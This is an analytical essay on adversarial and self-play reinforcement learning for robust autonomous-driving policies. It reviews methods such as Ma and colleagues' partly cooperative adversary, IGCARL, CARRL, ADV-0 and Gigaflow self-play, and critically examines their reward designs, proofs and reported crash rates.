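Suppose overtaking gains the car 1 when the driver ahead is ordinary and costs it $L$ when he is hostile, while waiting scores 0. If a share $h$ of drivers are hostile and the car can't tell which, overtaking is worthwhile only when

$$(1-h) - hL > 0, \qquad\text{or}\qquad h<\frac{1}{1+L}.$$

With $L=100$, the car learns to overtake only if the share of training runs with a hostile driver is below about 1%. A car that meets a hostile driver in half of its training runs learns never to overtake. If only one real driver in 10,000 is hostile, that car gives up an expected payoff of about 0.99 at each opportunity to overtake.

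Ma and colleagues saw three kinds of failure when they trained drivers against a fully hostile adversary. Some drivers became so conservative that they performed poorly. Others failed so often early in training that they never recovered. The adversary also tended to apply the largest disturbance it could at every step, so the driver adapted to that one pattern and handled others badly.

Their remedy was to make the adversary partly cooperative. Its reward became

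$$r_{\text{adv}} = -r_{\text{car}} + r_c,$$

where $r_c$ is a bonus for staying below the maximum disturbance. The intention was that a weak driver would face mild disturbances, since these already cause it trouble, and that stronger ones would become worthwhile as the driver improved.

The adversary received a large bonus of 3 per time step for each of the two disturbances it kept under the limit, or 6 for both, while the car could earn at most 3.5 per step. The adversary therefore gained at least 2.5 for every step in which it kept both under the limit and the car stayed on the road. Running the car off the road ended the run and gave the adversary at most 11. Against a car that was driving well, the adversary did better by ending the run this way only in about the last four of the 200 steps. A disturbance just under the limit earned the same bonus as no disturbance, so the reward encouraged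 the adversary to make driving harder more than to find the smallest disturbance that would cause a crash.

Ma and colleagues report that the resulting policy drove more efficiently and crashed less than one from ordinary reinforcement learning, so robustness did not make normal driving worse. They also tested their policies on a vehicle model closer to a real test car, whose steering did not follow commands perfectly. This tests robustness to modelling errors, but not performance against a new adversary trained to beat the final policy.

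### Adversaries that care only about crashes

Two later methods changed the adversary's goal instead of softening it. In both, the adversary alters the numbers that describe the car's surroundings, such as the distance and speed of nearby vehicles, by at most a small amount $\epsilon$. Another road user could not do this by driving, so the change represents a hacked or faulty sensor. The car must make an unprotected left turn across oncoming traffic in the simulator SUMO.

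The car's reward at each step is

$$r = \frac{v}{v_{\max}} - c,$$

where $v$ is its speed and $c$ is 1 in a collision and 0 otherwise. An adversary that minimised this reward would gain as much from stopping a fast car for one step as from the collision penalty itself, although a crash can also cut off the rewards of later steps. The researchers therefore gave the adversary a reward of 1 for a collision and nothing for slowing the car. The game is then general-sum, because a delay harms the car without helping the adversary.

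IGCARL, the method in *Robust Driving Control for Autonomous Vehicles* (October 2025), trains an adversary to plan several steps ahead and puts two constraints on the car. When the car's observations are correct, it should avoid actions that the adversary's network rates as likely to lead to a collision. When the observations are altered, its action should stay close to the one it would have taken with correct observations.

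Without attacks, IGCARL succeeded in every run, at an average speed about 4% below the fastest method's. At $\epsilon=0.05$ it completed 87.2% of runs, compared with 68.2% for DARRL, the best of six other methods. At $\epsilon=0.01$, however, three of the six did slightly better than IGCARL, which completed 96.0% of runs, compared with 99.2% for the best method.

IGCARL's success rate was 74.5% at $\epsilon=0.03$, lower than its 87.2% at $\epsilon=0.05$, even though an adversary with the larger limit can make every change allowed under the smaller one. If the same trained policy faced both attacks, a best response at 0.05 would have held its success rate to 74.5% or less, so 87.2% overstates its robustness.

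*Sparse Threats, Focused Defense* (Wei, Fan and colleagues, 2026) presents CARRL, which lets the adversary attack in at most five of a run's 30 steps. The adversary therefore has to learn which moments are critical, and the driver has few attacked steps to learn from. To compensate, CARRL stores attacked and ordinary steps separately and takes half of each training batch from the attacked ones. It also limits how much an attack may change the driver's action probabilities.

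| Success rate | No attack | $\epsilon=0.03$ | $\epsilon=0.05$ | $\epsilon=0.07$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CARRL** | 100% | 96.3% | 95.6% | 61.3% |
| **SAC_Lag, the best alternative under attack** | 96.3% | 68.0% | 48.2% | 38.7% |
| **PPO, ordinary reinforcement learning** | 100% | 17.8% | 12.7% | 10.0% |

Without attacks, CARRL averaged 10.98 m/s, about 15% slower than PPO's 12.97 m/s, though both completed every left turn. Wei and colleagues regard this as a justified trade-off for safety, but it makes the car slower in normal traffic, where there is no attack to defend against.

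They also removed the budget and let the adversary attack at every step. CARRL had a 26.8% lower collision rate than a version of the driver trained against such continuous attacks, but its success rate was also 6.5% lower. More of its runs must therefore have ended with neither a crash nor a completed turn, which suggests that the car sometimes avoided danger by waiting.

Neither paper states whether the researchers trained a new adversary against the finished policy. IGCARL's tests include random noise and a simpler attack that uses the policy's own gradients, and CARRL's include other traffic densities, but these could all miss a weakness that a new adversary would learn to exploit. Comparisons between methods also need care, because DARRL completed 98.5% of runs without attacks in one study and 81.7% in the other, even though much the same team ran both on the same kind of left turn.

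### ADV-0

*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) returns to the zero-sum game but keeps the adversary close to normal traffic. Its method, ADV-0, starts with a model trained on recorded driving, $G_{\text{ref}}$, which proposes paths for another vehicle and gives each a probability. The adversary $G$ is an adjustable copy. In the idealised game, driver and adversary solve

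$$\max_\pi \min_G\; \mathbb E\Big[\sum_t \gamma^t r_t\Big] + \tau\, D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,G_{\text{ref}}).$$

The Kullback-Leibler divergence $D_{\text{KL}}$ is zero when $G$ and $G_{\text{ref}}$ agree and grows as they diverge, so the adversary pays for unusual behaviour. The temperature $\tau$ sets the price. If $J(\pi,Y)$ is the driver's total reward when the other vehicle takes path $Y$, the best adversary chooses that path with probability

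$$G^*(Y) \propto G_{\text{ref}}(Y)\, e^{-J(\pi,Y)/\tau}.$$

Suppose the driver gets a reward of 50 when the other vehicle keeps its lane and 40 when it cuts in, which it normally does 2% of the time. At a temperature of $\tau=5$, the best adversary cuts in 13% of the time, and at $\tau=2$ it does so 75% of the time. At still lower temperatures it cuts in almost every time, as a fully hostile adversary would.

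The software takes candidate paths from $G$ and estimates the driver's score against each by laying the path over the driver's recent drives, without simulating how the driver would react. It then compares the paths in pairs and adjusts $G$ to make the more damaging one more likely, a technique borrowed from training language models on human preferences. When the researchers checked the estimates against 12,800 full simulations, the paths chosen by estimate left the driver with a reward of 29.9, while the worst candidates left it with 27.6. The training adversary was therefore somewhat weaker than the best response among its own candidates.

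#### What the convergence proof assumes

The paper proves that an idealised version of the training converges to a unique Nash equilibrium. The proof assumes that the adversary finds its exact optimum in every round and that the driver's policy improves exactly as the theory requires. Each round then multiplies the remaining error by at most $\gamma$, so with $\gamma=0.99$, 459 rounds remove at least 99% of it. Neural networks trained on samples meet neither assumption. The driver's actual training also leaves out the divergence term, as the paper acknowledges, so the software solves a slightly different game from the one in the proof.

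Another difficulty is that the adversary in the proof effectively moves second. The central calculation finds the adversary's choice of paths separately for each driver action, then selects the driver's best single action. In the overtaking game with $\tau=0.1$ and a reference driver who drifts either way equally often, the selected action is to brake, for a payoff of 0.3. If both sides commit at once, the driver can guarantee 0.5 by tossing a coin. The convergence result therefore fits a game in which the adversary responds to the driver's action, while ADV-0's adversary chooses a whole path before the run starts. The equilibrium of ADV-0's game may require a driver who randomises.

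The paper also gives a lower bound on the driver's reward in real traffic:

$$J_{\text{real}} \ge J_{\text{adv}} - \frac{\gamma\sqrt2\,V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}(G\,\|\,G_{\text{ref}})},$$

where $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible total reward. With $\gamma=0.99$, a divergence of only 0.01 makes the subtracted term 14 times $V_{\max}$, so the bound guarantees nothing. It also assumes that real traffic behaves like $G_{\text{ref}}$, which would stop being true if people learned the car's rule and changed how they drive around it.

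#### Driving results

The researchers trained driving policies with six reinforcement learning algorithms in MetaDrive, a driving simulator, on scenes recorded by Waymo. They compared ADV-0 with training on recorded traffic alone, with a heuristic attack, and with CAT, an earlier method that selects paths likely to cause a collision. The table gives average crash rates, with a column for each type of test traffic, including attacks from SAGE, the generator with adjustable realism described earlier.

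| Training | Recorded traffic | ADV-0 attacks | CAT attacks | SAGE attacks | Heuristic attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Recorded traffic only** | 20.9% | 37.4% | 36.8% | 33.9% | 31.0% |
| **Heuristic attacks** | 20.1% | 33.1% | 31.1% | 31.2% | 27.9% |
| **CAT** | 18.3% | 33.2% | 31.3% | 30.7% | 26.1% |
| **ADV-0, adversary not updated** | 16.7% | 31.7% | 29.9% | 27.0% | 23.9% |
| **ADV-0, full method** | 15.9% | 28.9% | 27.1% | 26.3% | 21.7% |

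The full method had the lowest crash rate in every column. It also improved ordinary driving, with policies covering an average of 74.2% of their route in recorded traffic, up from 69.2% without adversarial training. Updating the adversary made little difference in recorded traffic, where it lowered the crash rate by only 0.8 percentage points, less than the typical variation of about 2 points between training runs.

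These policies still drive poorly. One that crashes in 16% of recorded scenes has much room to improve in ordinary traffic, and some of the benefit of adversarial training may have come from exposure to more difficult situations. It is less clear how much the method would help a policy that already drove well. The researchers also fine-tuned two existing planners, PlanTF and SMART. PlanTF's crash rate fell from 35.7% to 26.3% and SMART's from 39.6% to 30.5%. The researchers mention a loss of efficiency, although both planners completed more of their routes.

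The ADV-0 drivers trained without CAT, SAGE or the heuristic attack, so the gains extend beyond the adversary they practised against. The researchers also tested on unusually dangerous scenes from the recordings. When other vehicles could react, ADV-0 drivers had near misses in 63% of these scenes, compared with 83% for drivers trained with CAT and 90% for those trained on recordings alone. Both tests are good evidence that the drivers learned something general, but a low crash rate against adversaries newly trained against each final policy would be stronger evidence that the drivers are hard to exploit.

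The ADV-0 paper disagrees with the IGCARL and CARRL papers about what to reward the adversary for. The ADV-0 paper argues that an adversary rewarded only for collisions misses other failures, and its own adversary made cars stall at junctions and leave their intended path. The other two papers argue that an adversary rewarded for every kind of harm wastes effort on minor harms. The better choice depends on whom the car has to withstand. A self-interested driver or pedestrian mostly wants to get ahead and will find ways to delay the car, which a crash-only adversary isn't trained to find. Someone tampering with sensors to injure the passengers is closer to IGCARL's adversary.

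Training against the strongest adversary did not produce the best driving policy. The heuristic attack made an Intelligent Driver Model car crash in 74.7% of scenes, compared with 45.8% for ADV-0, yet policies trained against it did worse than policies trained with ADV-0, even when tested against heuristic attacks. ADV-0 also did worse when its temperature was so low that the adversary always chose the most damaging path.

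### Self-play without an adversary

A driving policy can also learn by sharing the road with copies of itself, as Apple researchers described in the 2025 paper *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*. Their simulator, Gigaflow, generated 1.6 billion kilometres of driving, and one computer with eight graphics processors could simulate 42 years of driving per hour. A single network controlled all the vehicles. Each vehicle had its own goal, and the software varied the vehicles' physical properties and reward weights. The network therefore drove among more and less aggressive versions of itself, but none of them were rewarded for making another vehicle fail.

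The resulting policy beat earlier methods on three independent driving benchmarks, although it had never trained on human driving. In simulation it averaged 17.5 years of continuous driving between incidents. The training therefore did not make ordinary driving worse, and it included no hostile traffic that could have made the cars over-cautious. Training without hostile traffic has a clear advantage in general-sum traffic, because most road users want to arrive safely and a car has to learn to cooperate with them.

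Those benchmarks do not train an adversary against the finished policy, so the results do not show how exploitable it is. In self-play, copies of one policy are not pushed to try everything a determined opponent would, and they may settle on conventions that other drivers don't share. The simulated robots that Gleave and colleagues attacked had also trained by self-play, and they lost to adversaries with far less training. Those were zero-sum games, in which the opponent always gains from the policy's failure. Engineers could measure how much of the same weakness a self-play driver has by freezing it and training two new adversaries, one rewarded for crashes and one for getting through traffic faster at the driver's expense.
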